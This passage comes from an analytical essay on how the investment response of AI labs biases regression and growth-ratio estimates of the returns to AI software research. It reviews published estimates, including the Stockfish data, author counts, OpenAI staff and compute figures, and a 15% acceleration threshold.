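In the first row the two errors are nearly equal, which pulls the ratio of the standardised coefficients towards 1. When A and research input have both grown steadily, a standardised ratio of 1 is equivalent to the growth-ratio estimate. Suppose the growth-ratio estimate is 1 and the true standardised values are 0.4 for λ and 0.8 for β, so that r is 0.5. The regression would give 1.37 for λ and 1.75 for β, a ratio of 0.78. If the true values were swapped, r would be 2 and the regression would give a ratio of 1.31.

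A regression on such data therefore provides little independent support for a growth-ratio estimate. Erdil and colleagues' results for the US economy show the expected pattern. Their exponents are very uncertain (λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β is 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51), and they can't rule out a λ of zero. Yet λ/β is 0.245, close to the 0.27 they get by dividing the growth rates. This agreement could mean that both figures are right, but it would also appear if the data were too collinear for the regression to give a different ratio.

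Griliches had similar doubts about studies that regress productivity growth on research spending and past productivity, whose equations most resemble the one above. He found their results interesting but not fully convincing, partly because using past productivity as a regressor creates statistical problems and partly because firms probably choose their research spending in response to productivity.

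### Using last year's effort

The usual remedy is to replace this year's effort with last year's, on the reasoning that this year's progress can't have caused last year's budget. *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect* (Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky, 2017) found 77 articles from 2014 in prominent political science journals that used lagged explanatory variables. Of these, 54 gave either this kind of reason for the lag or none.

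A regression of this year's progress on last year's research effort can still be biased. This year's progress can't have affected last year's budget, but last year's effort responded to last year's progress shock. If part of that shock persists into this year, last year's effort is correlated with this year's shock.

Consider a case that favours the remedy, in which research takes exactly a year to bear fruit. This year's pace depends on last year's effort with a λ of 0.5, and this year's effort responds to this year's pace with a κ of 0.5. Let φ be the fraction of a shock that carries over to the next year. The covariance between last year's effort and this year's shock is then φκσu²/(1 − κλφ), which is zero only if φ or κ is zero. With equal variances for the shocks and the outside variation, the estimates are:

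| Fraction of a shock that carries over (φ) | Estimate of λ from last year's effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |

The remedy removes the error completely if shocks die out within the year, but if 80% of a shock survives, the error is slightly larger than in the same-year example, where the estimate was 0.80. A new AI training method is likely to be a persistent shock, since labs spend years refining it and applying it to larger models.

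Bellemare and colleagues reach the same result for a hidden factor that affects both variables. They show that lagging the explanatory variable replaces one untestable assumption with another. The new assumption is that the hidden factor's past values don't affect its current value, which can't be checked without data on that factor. In their simulations, with 100 units observed over 50 periods, lagging was better than ignoring the problem only when the hidden factor had a weak influence on the explanatory variable and faded quickly. When the factor was persistent and the true effect was zero, the lagged regression almost always showed an effect anyway.

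They also simulated direct two-way causation, which is closer to the investment response. The lagged estimate was again biased, and as long as the reverse effect was smaller than the effect of interest, ignoring the reverse causation gave a smaller error than lagging did.

*On the Practice of Lagging Variables to Avoid Simultaneity* (Reed, 2015) also finds that lagging variables doesn't remove simultaneity bias. Reed proposes keeping this year's effort in the equation and using last year's as an instrument for it, which can work only if last year's effort has no direct effect on this year's progress. AI research probably doesn't meet that condition, because experiments from last autumn feed into models trained this spring. Bellemare and colleagues doubt the proposal more generally, because a persistent hidden factor also contaminates the instrument.

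### Investors who see progress coming

Lagged effort fails if people can foresee shocks, even when the shocks don't persist. A lab's managers may know that a method works in small tests long before it affects any public measure of efficiency, and they can tell investors. The investors then pay for chips before the progress that prompted the spending appears in the data.

If investors set effort a year ahead in proportion to the pace they expect, the original formula still applies, but the variance of the shocks, σu², is replaced in both places by the variance of the part of the shocks that investors foresee. With λ and κ at 0.5 and equal variances as before, perfect foresight gives an estimate of 0.80, the same as when effort responds within the year. If investors foresee half of the variance, the estimate is 0.67, and if they foresee none of it, the estimate is correct. The one-year shift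 itself does not affect the estimate, because the regression already uses the previous year's effort.

Doraszelski and Jaumandreu estimated how much firms foresee, using data on more than 1,800 Spanish manufacturers in the 1990s. Surprises that firms couldn't have predicted when they set their research budgets accounted for between 25% and 75% of the variance in productivity, depending on the industry. If AI investors foresaw the remaining share of progress shocks, also 25% to 75%, the estimate in the example would lie between 0.59 and 0.74.

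That is only a rough guide, because the predictable part of Spanish firms' productivity includes the effect of their own research, which is not a shock. AI investors could also foresee less than a firm's own managers, who see the experiments, or more, if labs show them results in private. But the Spanish firms foresaw some changes in their productivity and not others, so it seems unlikely that AI investors foresee everything or nothing.

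Griliches saw that firms' foresight makes it hard to use timing to tell whether research drives output or output drives research. He wrote that output depends on past research, while research depends on past output and on what firms expect of the future. An analyst might separate the two effects with long data series and detailed assumptions about delays. This is much harder with a few observations per firm, because firms form their expectations from the same current and past data that the analyst would use to separate the effects.

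### Why coming first doesn't prove causation

A more formal way to use timing is to test whether past effort helps predict progress after accounting for past progress. If it does, economists say that effort Granger-causes progress, after the economist Clive Granger, although the test is of prediction rather than causation. It is stricter than checking which series rose first, because effort must add information that past progress doesn't already contain.

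Investors who have seen a lab's unpublished results can anticipate its progress, so their spending would Granger-cause progress even if the chips they bought were never used. Similarly, people who carry umbrellas in the morning because they have seen the forecast help to predict rain in the afternoon, even for someone with a complete record of past rainfall.

Monetary economists argued for decades over whether the money supply drives the economy, and much of the argument was about timing. *The Relationship Between Financial Indicators and Economic Activity*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports that Christopher Sims concluded in 1972 that money led income in the United States. Researchers using similar methods on British data found that income led money, and Canadian studies produced conflicting results. Tobin, the Yale economist, held that leads and lags are no evidence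 about causation. To make the point, he built one model in which money drove the business cycle and another in which it had no causal role, and compared the timing that each implied.

Such tests can be useful, so Tobin's verdict is too harsh if it means otherwise. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) tested whether advertising raises total consumer spending or follows it, judging each model by how well it forecast data not used to fit it. They found some evidence that consumption caused advertising, as one would expect if companies set their advertising budgets by their sales, but no good evidence that advertising caused consumption. A similar finding for AI, with progress predicting later research effort, would be useful evidence of an investment response. A finding that effort predicts later progress would be much harder to interpret, because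 the research could have caused the progress or funders could have foreseen it.

AI data are also poorly suited to the test. Douglas and Verstyuk say that even several decades of annual observations are statistically a small sample, because each year's value is so close to the last. The leading labs have existed for far less time. When researchers take up a new model within weeks, effort and progress rise in the same year, so annual data don't show which came first and the test can't attribute the rise to either.

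## How the investment response distorts growth-ratio estimates

Dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research input avoids some of the problems with regressions. The calculation does not require year-to-year variation in effort or depend on which series rose first. Reverse causality also does not bias the estimate if both series grow at constant rates and the law of motion stays the same, because the ratio of their growth rates then equals r whatever made research input grow.

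Write g_A for the growth rate of A, which is the pace of progress, and g_I for the growth rate of research input. Taking logarithms of the law of motion and differentiating with respect to time gives:

growth rate of g_A = λ · g_I − β · g_A

Growing effort raises the pace, and rising difficulty lowers it. When the pace is constant, the left side is zero, so λ · g_I equals β · g_A, and g_A / g_I equals λ/β, which is r. The derivation doesn't depend on why effort grew. The ratio would be the same whether labs expanded because investors admired their models or because a government paid them to.

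The defence fails when the pace is changing. Rearranging the equation without setting the left side to zero gives:

g_A / g_I = r − (growth rate of g_A) / (β · g_I)

The measured ratio is too low when progress is accelerating and too high when it is slowing. Suppose research input triples each year and the pace of progress has doubled over three years. The ratio then understates r by 0.21 if β is 1, and by 0.42 if β is 0.5. Correcting for this requires a value for β, which can't be estimated from the growth rates alone. Erdil and colleagues point out that if two series both grow exponentially, only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from them.

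Cunningham and colleagues think the pace has been steady enough for the ratio to be a reasonable benchmark, though they don't expect this to last if AI starts to speed up its own development. The steady pace may already have ended. Chan and colleagues report that the length of task AI systems can complete used to double about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extra training compute could explain part of that speed-up, so it doesn't prove that A is growing faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that software progress may have sped up with the recent rise of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. If software progress did speed up, growth ratios estimated from recent data are too low.

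### When budgets follow capability

The investment response can itself change the pace of progress. Take the simplest case, in which research input depends only on the level of A:

I = c · A^η

Research input then grows at η · g_A, so the growth ratio is:

g_A / g_I = 1/η

The ratio depends only on how strongly budgets respond to capability (η), not on the returns to research effort. It would be 1/η even if research had no effect and all the progress came from luck.

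Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so the true r is 1.2, and A is tripling each year at the start of the record:

| Budget response (η) | Growth ratio | What happens to progress | Yearly growth of A after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | accelerates | 7.1-fold |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | stays constant | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | slows | 1.8-fold |

If η is 1, budgets grow fast enough to more than offset rising difficulty, so progress accelerates and the growth ratio underestimates r. If η is 0.5, budgets grow too slowly to offset it, so progress slows and the ratio overestimates r. The ratio equals r only when η is 1/r, or 0.83, which keeps the rate of progress constant.

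Existing measurements of efficiency are too imprecise for an analyst to notice that yearly growth had changed from threefold to sevenfold, which would be a reason to distrust the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that A triples each year, for which Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. All three final growth rates in the table fall within that interval.

One-for-one budgeting would therefore produce a measured ratio near 1, whatever the returns to research. Companies plausibly do budget in roughly this way. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that efficiency gains usually cause companies to "spend more, not less" on training. Amodei says they put the whole gain into smarter models and are limited only by their finances. His remark supports a positive η but doesn't show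 that η equals 1.

The same two growth rates can be used to estimate either η or r, depending on what we assume, and we can't determine from the rates alone which assumption is right. Dividing the growth of compute spending by the growth of A gave an η of 1 for OpenAI, assuming that progress caused all the spending. Inverting that ratio gives an r of 1, assuming that growth was steady and the law of motion was stable.

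However, if budgets had followed capability exactly one-for-one, the historical pace of progress would be very informative. Forecasters expect this same relation, I = c · A, after full automation. With no other source of growth, an r above 1 would already have made progress accelerate, and an r below 1 would have made it slow. A constant pace, unlike a growth ratio of 1, would therefore be evidence that r is 1.

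### Outside growth and slow adjustment

Research input also grows for reasons that have little to do with better algorithms, such as cheaper chips. Suppose these causes alone would make it grow at a constant rate n, and the investment response adds η · g_A to that rate. If η is below 1/r, the pace of progress eventually becomes constant and the growth ratio settles at r, so the investment response doesn't bias the estimate in the long run. If η is above 1/r, progress keeps accelerating and the ratio approaches 1/η, which is lower than r.

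The leading AI labs have short records, so it matters how long the pace of progress takes to settle. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that it settles quickly. In their model, experiment compute is the only research input, and it grows so fast that half of any gap between the current pace and the steady pace closes within months.

When all growth in research input comes from outside, the half-life of the gap is about ln 2 / (λ · g_I). With a λ of 0.6 and research input tripling each year, the half-life is about 13 months. In the US productivity data that Erdil and colleagues analyse, research input grew by only 5.15% a year, so even a λ of 1 implies a half-life of more than 13 years. This helps explain their finding that growth ratios work well when λ is large and can mislead when it is small.

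When investment responds to progress, only the outside growth in research input closes the gap, so the half-life becomes ln 2 / (λ · n). The half-life is longer because a burst of fast progress attracts more research effort, which keeps progress fast. With η = 0.5 and the values of λ and β used above, the response supplies 60% of the steady growth in research input. If research input still triples each year, the half-life rises from 13 months to about two and a half years. A five-year record would then cover only two half-lives, and a new method or a funding boom could disturb the pace again before it settled.

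Whitfill and colleagues base a forecast on the historical relation between compute and the length of task that models can complete. Since both have grown at steady rates, they conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length. They checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. Task length rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales.

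That is good evidence about training compute, because the algorithms stayed the same. But the forecast also depends on whether compute for experiments produced the better algorithms, which the comparison doesn't test. If compute budgets grew partly because models were improving, algorithms might keep improving faster than the forecast implies after compute growth slows.

### Research effort missing from the data

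Progress can also raise inputs that the analyst doesn't count. Suppose A triples each year while research staff double. Dividing the growth rates gives ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. If AI assistance also raises each researcher's output by 50% a year, effective labour triples and the ratio falls to 1.0. Counting only staff therefore makes an r on the dividing line look like one that implies rapid acceleration.

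A 1.5-fold increase a year is plausible for the recent past. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity in early 2025 were not conclusively above zero. By early 2026, technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. If effective labour per person had risen by those amounts in a year, the ratio in the example would be between 1.07 and 0.79. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain, which would lower the ratio to 0.53, but Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. All these gains are self-reported, and a researcher who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily do twice as much research.

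When AI assistance began matters as much as its size. If it has long been growing 1.5-fold a year, the full count correctly gives 1.0. If it began this year, after a long period in which staff doubled and A tripled each year, r is actually 1.58. The full count still gives 1.0 for now, because research input has just started to triple each year but the pace of progress hasn't yet responded. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Growth ratios from this period could therefore be too high if they omit AI labour and too low if they include it.

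Cunningham and colleagues measure research input by weighting the growth of each component by its share of research spending, so even a hundredfold increase in compute for AI research agents may not change the total much if its share starts small. If spending on agents rose from 0.1% to 10% of all research spending while other spending stayed the same, research input would rise by about 11% at constant prices. But a better model does more work per dollar, so a measure based on spending understates the growth of AI labour unless the price index adjusts for quality.

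A staff count also leaves out compute for experiments, which is a larger omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If labour is weighted at one third and compute at two thirds, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the ratio in the example falls from 1.58 to 1.07 before accounting for AI assistance.

The 1.07 figure is the return to expanding labour and compute together. Forecasting progress with a fixed stock of chips requires the return to labour alone, which Chan and colleagues note is lower. If the weights also describe how much each input contributes, labour's return is a third of 1.07, or 0.36. It would be higher if researchers could easily replace experiments with thought, and lower if they couldn't. Dividing the growth of A by the growth of staff doesn't measure labour's return when compute has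 been growing too.

### How labs match compute to algorithms

The growth ratio also requires an estimate of g_A, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and that estimate depends on how labs invest. Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so analysts collect the training compute, test results and release dates of many models, work out how much of the improvement compute explains, and attribute the rest to better software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with how economists measure a country's productivity growth as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain.

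Many statistical estimates assume that all labs have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that labs differ, and that they choose how much compute and data to use after testing their algorithms in smaller experiments. The largest training runs may therefore use unusually good algorithms. An analyst who doesn't observe algorithm quality will attribute some of its effect to compute or data. This understates software progress, so the estimates of g_A and the growth ratio are too low.

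Labs with better algorithms could also do smaller training runs. A company with better algorithms might already have the leading model at a modest scale and see no reason to train a larger one. A lab might also have limited access to chips, as DeepSeek did under export controls when it developed its compute-saving methods. When this happens, the analyst underestimates the effect of scale and overestimates software progress.

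Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes of real models, with true software efficiency growth set at 45% a year. The estimated growth rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Since g_A is the numerator of the growth ratio, a true r of 1 would appear as 0.37 in the first case and 2.07 in the second. The size of the error depends on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

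Real estimates may be too high. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent for how strongly more data improves a model is about 0.37, but the statistical study behind the threefold figure estimated it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means that the study overstated the growth rate of software efficiency about ninefold.

An error that large is hard to believe, because it would reduce a tripling each year to growth of about 13%. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same training compute, and finds that their scores on a general-knowledge test imply yearly gains of twofold to fivefold. Whitfill also warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Even so, Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the original study, calls the objection potentially devastating.

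### Algorithms that need large scale

Compute can raise measured efficiency even if every lab uses the same algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the same statistical study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main language model design before the transformer, although multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7.

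In a comparison at different scales, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gave transformers a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, added a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. These two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain that could be reconstructed, measured in logarithms. That total was 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold.

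The transformer dates from 2017, but its measured advantage kept growing because labs trained ever larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows at about the historical rate of fourfold a year. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all compared with a simpler transformer. If research input tripled each year over the same period and nobody invented anything, an analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would still get a growth ratio of 0.44.

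In this example, the investment response looks like a return on research. Better models attract money, the money pays for larger training runs, and the larger runs make an old algorithm look more efficient. This can happen even if additional researchers discover nothing. Epoch AI concludes that existing models of automated research overstate its returns because they leave out training compute as a source of software progress.

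Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much this could matter, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at a level typical of 2017, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. The growth rate at fixed compute is about half as high, so a growth ratio of 1 would fall to about 0.5. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the single switch from LSTMs to transformers.

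The evidence for dependence on scale is suggestive, but the estimates are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute for which they estimate the gains, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimated gains. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. On the other hand, the researchers assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which increased with scale.

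Josephson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate study. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold in a small model, while the transformer's gain at large scale was 10-fold to 50-fold. But they classified algorithms partly by which ones appeared only in the largest models, and labs may have had other reasons for using them there. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities continued to improve in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which fits better with improved training data as the explanation than with scale.

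Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual calculation is wrong. It assumes that capability equals A · T, where T is training compute, so dividing capability by T gives A. They contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

In this model, better algorithms raise capability only while algorithm quality, A, is below compute, T. Once A exceeds T, capability is T², so measured efficiency, which is capability divided by compute, equals T. Measured efficiency then grows exactly as fast as compute, however much algorithms improve. If compute stopped growing, capability would stop growing too.

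A more hopeful interpretation is that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A lab that expects ten times as much compute in two years has little reason to perfect methods for today's scale, and a lab short of compute couldn't test methods that need far more than it has. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors decide what to look for based partly on the conditions they expect.

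On this interpretation, the slow progress that Forethought calculates for fixed compute is not a reliable forecast either, because few researchers were trying to improve models at that scale. If chips became scarce, people or AI systems might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic labs already do this to some extent. The labs' progress would be a better guide to research returns at fixed compute than that of companies whose budgets were growing severalfold a year. However, academics also borrow ideas those companies paid to discover.

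## How exposed the published AI estimates are

No published estimate of r for AI corrects for the investment response. How much that response distorts an estimate depends mostly on how research effort is measured. Erdil and colleagues counted tests of a chess program and, for other kinds of software, the people who wrote academic papers. Later estimates use the staff and chips of AI companies, whose budgets grew after their models succeeded.

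### A chess program with no investors

The Stockfish record runs from 2013 to 2024 and is far more detailed than anything available for AI labs. Developers propose changes to the program, and volunteers' computers test whether each change makes it stronger. Erdil and colleagues have daily test counts and 255 measurements of playing strength in Elo points, the usual rating scale for chess. They convert Elo points into efficiency using the known benefit of extra computing time, so that about 99 points correspond to a doubling of efficiency.

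Fitting the law of motion by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed record most probable, gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The growth ratio is nearly three times as high, at 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%.

The fitted exponents can explain the gap. At those growth rates, they imply that the pace of progress was falling by about 17% a year, because the difficulty of improving the program was growing faster than the amount of testing. A growth ratio is too high when progress is slowing. However, this explanation is only as reliable as the fit, and Erdil and colleagues warn that effort may depend on how promising the work looks.

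Their statistical tests don't address that problem. If testing had no effect, a relation this strong would appear by chance about 0.4% of the time. When they fitted the model to the first 80% of the record, it gave the remaining 20% about 16 times as high a probability if it included effort. Both results are evidence that testing and progress moved together, but they could also appear if volunteers test more after good news, even if the extra testing achieved little.

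Erdil and colleagues don't examine what makes people test more. Developers probably have more ideas to try when a new approach opens up, as in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network and its efficiency jumped. Volunteers may be more willing to lend computers to a program that is visibly improving. Also, if the platform ends a test once the result is clear, large improvements need fewer games to confirm, so the same computers complete more tests when progress is fast. These effects would all make the estimate of λ too high. The estimate would be too low if volunteers added computers because the remaining improvements had become too small to detect without them.

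Even a weak response of testing to the pace of progress, in either direction, would change the conclusion. Suppose β is known and outside causes of testing vary as much as the progress shocks. If a 1% faster pace raises testing by 0.2%, an estimated λ of 0.39 corresponds to a true λ of 0.21, and r is 0.44. If a 1% faster pace reduces testing by 0.2%, the same estimate corresponds to a true λ of 0.61, and r is 1.28.

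Even so, chess is probably the least exposed of the published cases. Stockfish is free, so a better version doesn't bring in revenue to spend on testing, and volunteers probably respond less strongly to progress than AI investors do. Some of the variation in testing must come from causes unrelated to chess, such as volunteers replacing old computers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate more weight than those for other software because the chess data are better. It is less clear how much the return to improving a chess program tells us about the return to improving language models.

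### Authors who follow success

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of different authors publishing in each field.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
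| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

An average rate of progress can't determine λ and β separately, so Erdil and colleagues started from a broad range of plausible values and used the observed rate to narrow it. They chose the starting range so that steady growth in both effort and efficiency was the typical case, which helps explain why the medians for the two AI fields are so close to the growth ratios. Those medians are in effect growth-ratio estimates with an uncertainty range, and they have the same weaknesses.

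The high value for SAT solvers deserves little weight. It relies on a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues converted this finding into a doubling time using the two-year doubling of hardware performance under Moore's law.

In computer vision, progress probably changed the measure of effort. The count includes only authors whose papers the database labels as both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). Deep learning was a minority method in 2012 and became the standard one because it worked. A vision researcher who switched to it in 2014 would enter the count as a new author, even after ten years of work on the same problems. The growth ratio implies that the count rose about 1.9-fold a year. If real effort rose only 1.5-fold a year, the ratio would be 2.3 instead of 1.45.

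Success also attracted money for chips. Leaving chips out of the estimate makes r too high for a forecast that holds compute fixed, so the two errors bias r in opposite directions.

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill used the same method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli lists their values as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). The computer vision figure had been 1.44 a year earlier.

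Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a count of language researchers misses others whose work improved language models. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, which owe much to computer vision researchers. Ho and Whitfill also assume that software progress was constant, but suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. If so, the paper's estimates are too low.

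Their adjustment for compute matters more than either problem. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. On a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, the return to expanding labour alone is then a third of r. That reduces 1.89 to 0.63 and 1.26 to 0.42, so every central estimate falls below 1.

Chan and colleagues base their forecast of rapid acceleration on the unadjusted figures, though they warn that growth in compute biases these figures upwards. They add that most estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases them downwards. The uncertainties they list do not include how research labour responds to progress.

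Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months until progress is ten times faster also depends on the separate values of λ and β, which the data barely constrain. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. If both exponents were half the size Chan and colleagues assume, their ratio r would still be 1.39, but the wait would be about 32 months.

Other forecasts draw on the same kind of evidence. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli describes this range as based on how quickly efficiency doubled in several fields and how quickly inputs grew. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. In an online discussion, Davidson said it is very hard to attribute progress to compute or to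 researchers when both rise together. The 1-to-4 range starts exactly at the dividing line, so if it is biased upward even slightly, it should include values at which progress fades.

### Staff and chips at successful companies

Author counts also miss much of the work inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's figures since November 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, they put growth in research input at about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about 0.96 for labour and compute together.

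The period begins with the release of ChatGPT, and the data come from the company that released it, so much of the growth in effort was probably a response to ChatGPT's success. A growth ratio is too low just after a funding boom begins, because the pace of progress takes time to catch up. Suppose r is 1.2, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and research input has long doubled each year. If new funding makes research input grow 3.2-fold a year instead, the ratio immediately drops from 1.2 to 0.72, and it takes almost a year and a half to recover half of that drop.

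Tadepalli's estimate, dated 27 October 2026, is the newest considered here and has a similar problem. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold, so r is 1.07. Tadepalli acknowledges that the two rates come from different periods. The labour figure mostly covers the years since late 2022. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to a study of April 2024 to November 2025, and the rest to studies covering about a decade from 2012.

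The choice of companies matters even more. The labour figure comes from leading labs, but Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that rate would raise r above 4. Leading labs' hiring from other labs may explain part of the gap, but the sector-wide figure probably also includes many people who contribute little to the most advanced models.

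Including compute for experiments again moves the estimate in the other direction. When Tadepalli includes it, research input grows about 3.2-fold a year, which lowers r to 0.80. The efficiency figure also includes gains that appear only in large training runs. Of the four rates that Tadepalli averages, the one that excludes such gains is about 9% a year, and using it alone would give an r of about 0.1. A forecast with fixed compute needs to exclude these gains, but that rate has only a sixth of the weight in the average.

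The study with half the weight infers efficiency from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits to win customers. If investors funded some of these price cuts, the estimate would wrongly count them as software improvements.

Tadepalli also calculates a separate return for capability, which depends on how quickly AI takes over research tasks that only people could do. The central value is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In this model, progress accelerates without more compute or people only if the returns for efficiency and capability are both above 1. Both are above 1 in 49% of simulations. In the capability estimate, software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and training compute accounts for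 the rest. With the other inputs unchanged, the central value would fall below 1 only if software's share were below about 13%. Wrongly crediting software with progress that came from compute is therefore less of a threat to this estimate than to the one for efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of r is the hardest to interpret. They get 1 from efficiency and research input that both triple each year. But if budgets follow capability one-for-one, the growth ratio is 1 whatever the true return, as the previous section showed. Their estimate also depends heavily on the measure of efficiency. By one of the other measures they list, small-scale training becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year, which would give an r of 0.37. By another, the whole process of developing a model becomes ten times as efficient each year, which would give 2.1.

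### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use their r of 1 to ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their condition for acceleration is:

r × (proportional gain in research effort per point) × (points gained per unit rise in log A) > 1

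They estimate the last term at 6.5 by comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. If r is 1, each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even the doubtful fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported amounts to about 9% a point when spread over those 16 points, well below the threshold. The smaller gains in METR's survey would amount to 2% to 4% a point.

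Any error in r changes the threshold:

| True r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill's value for language models) | 8% |

If r is about 1.8, the threshold falls to the estimated 9%, and the calculation no longer shows that AI's contribution is too small. If the gain is 4% per point, r would have to be nearly 4 for this to happen.

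The investment response also affects the 9%. The condition requires the gain from a better model when compute is fixed, but researchers became more productive partly because they ran many more AI agents. Labs could afford the chips for those agents because revenue and investment had risen. Some of the apparent benefit of better models therefore came from larger budgets, so 9% is too high for this purpose. But an average over 16 points could understate the gain from the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing.

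### Funding in the estimate but not in the forecast

A forecast of software-only acceleration holds money and chips fixed. Epoch AI calls this conservative because progress could be faster if the stock of compute also grew. But the forecast is conservative only if the estimate of r also excludes what growing compute contributed to past progress. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms.

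Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed a model that separates the sources of feedback, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In the research loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more research and finds still better algorithms. In one funding loop, more capable AI earns money that pays for research compute. In a second funding loop, the money buys training compute or data, which makes models more capable without better algorithms. Progress accelerates if the combined strength of the loops is above 1. A software-only forecast includes only the research loop.

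A simplified version of the model shows what happens when an estimate of λ has absorbed the funding response. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the stock of research chips grows by η% when A rises by 1%. Research input is then proportional to A^(1+η), and the law of motion becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ(1+η) − β)

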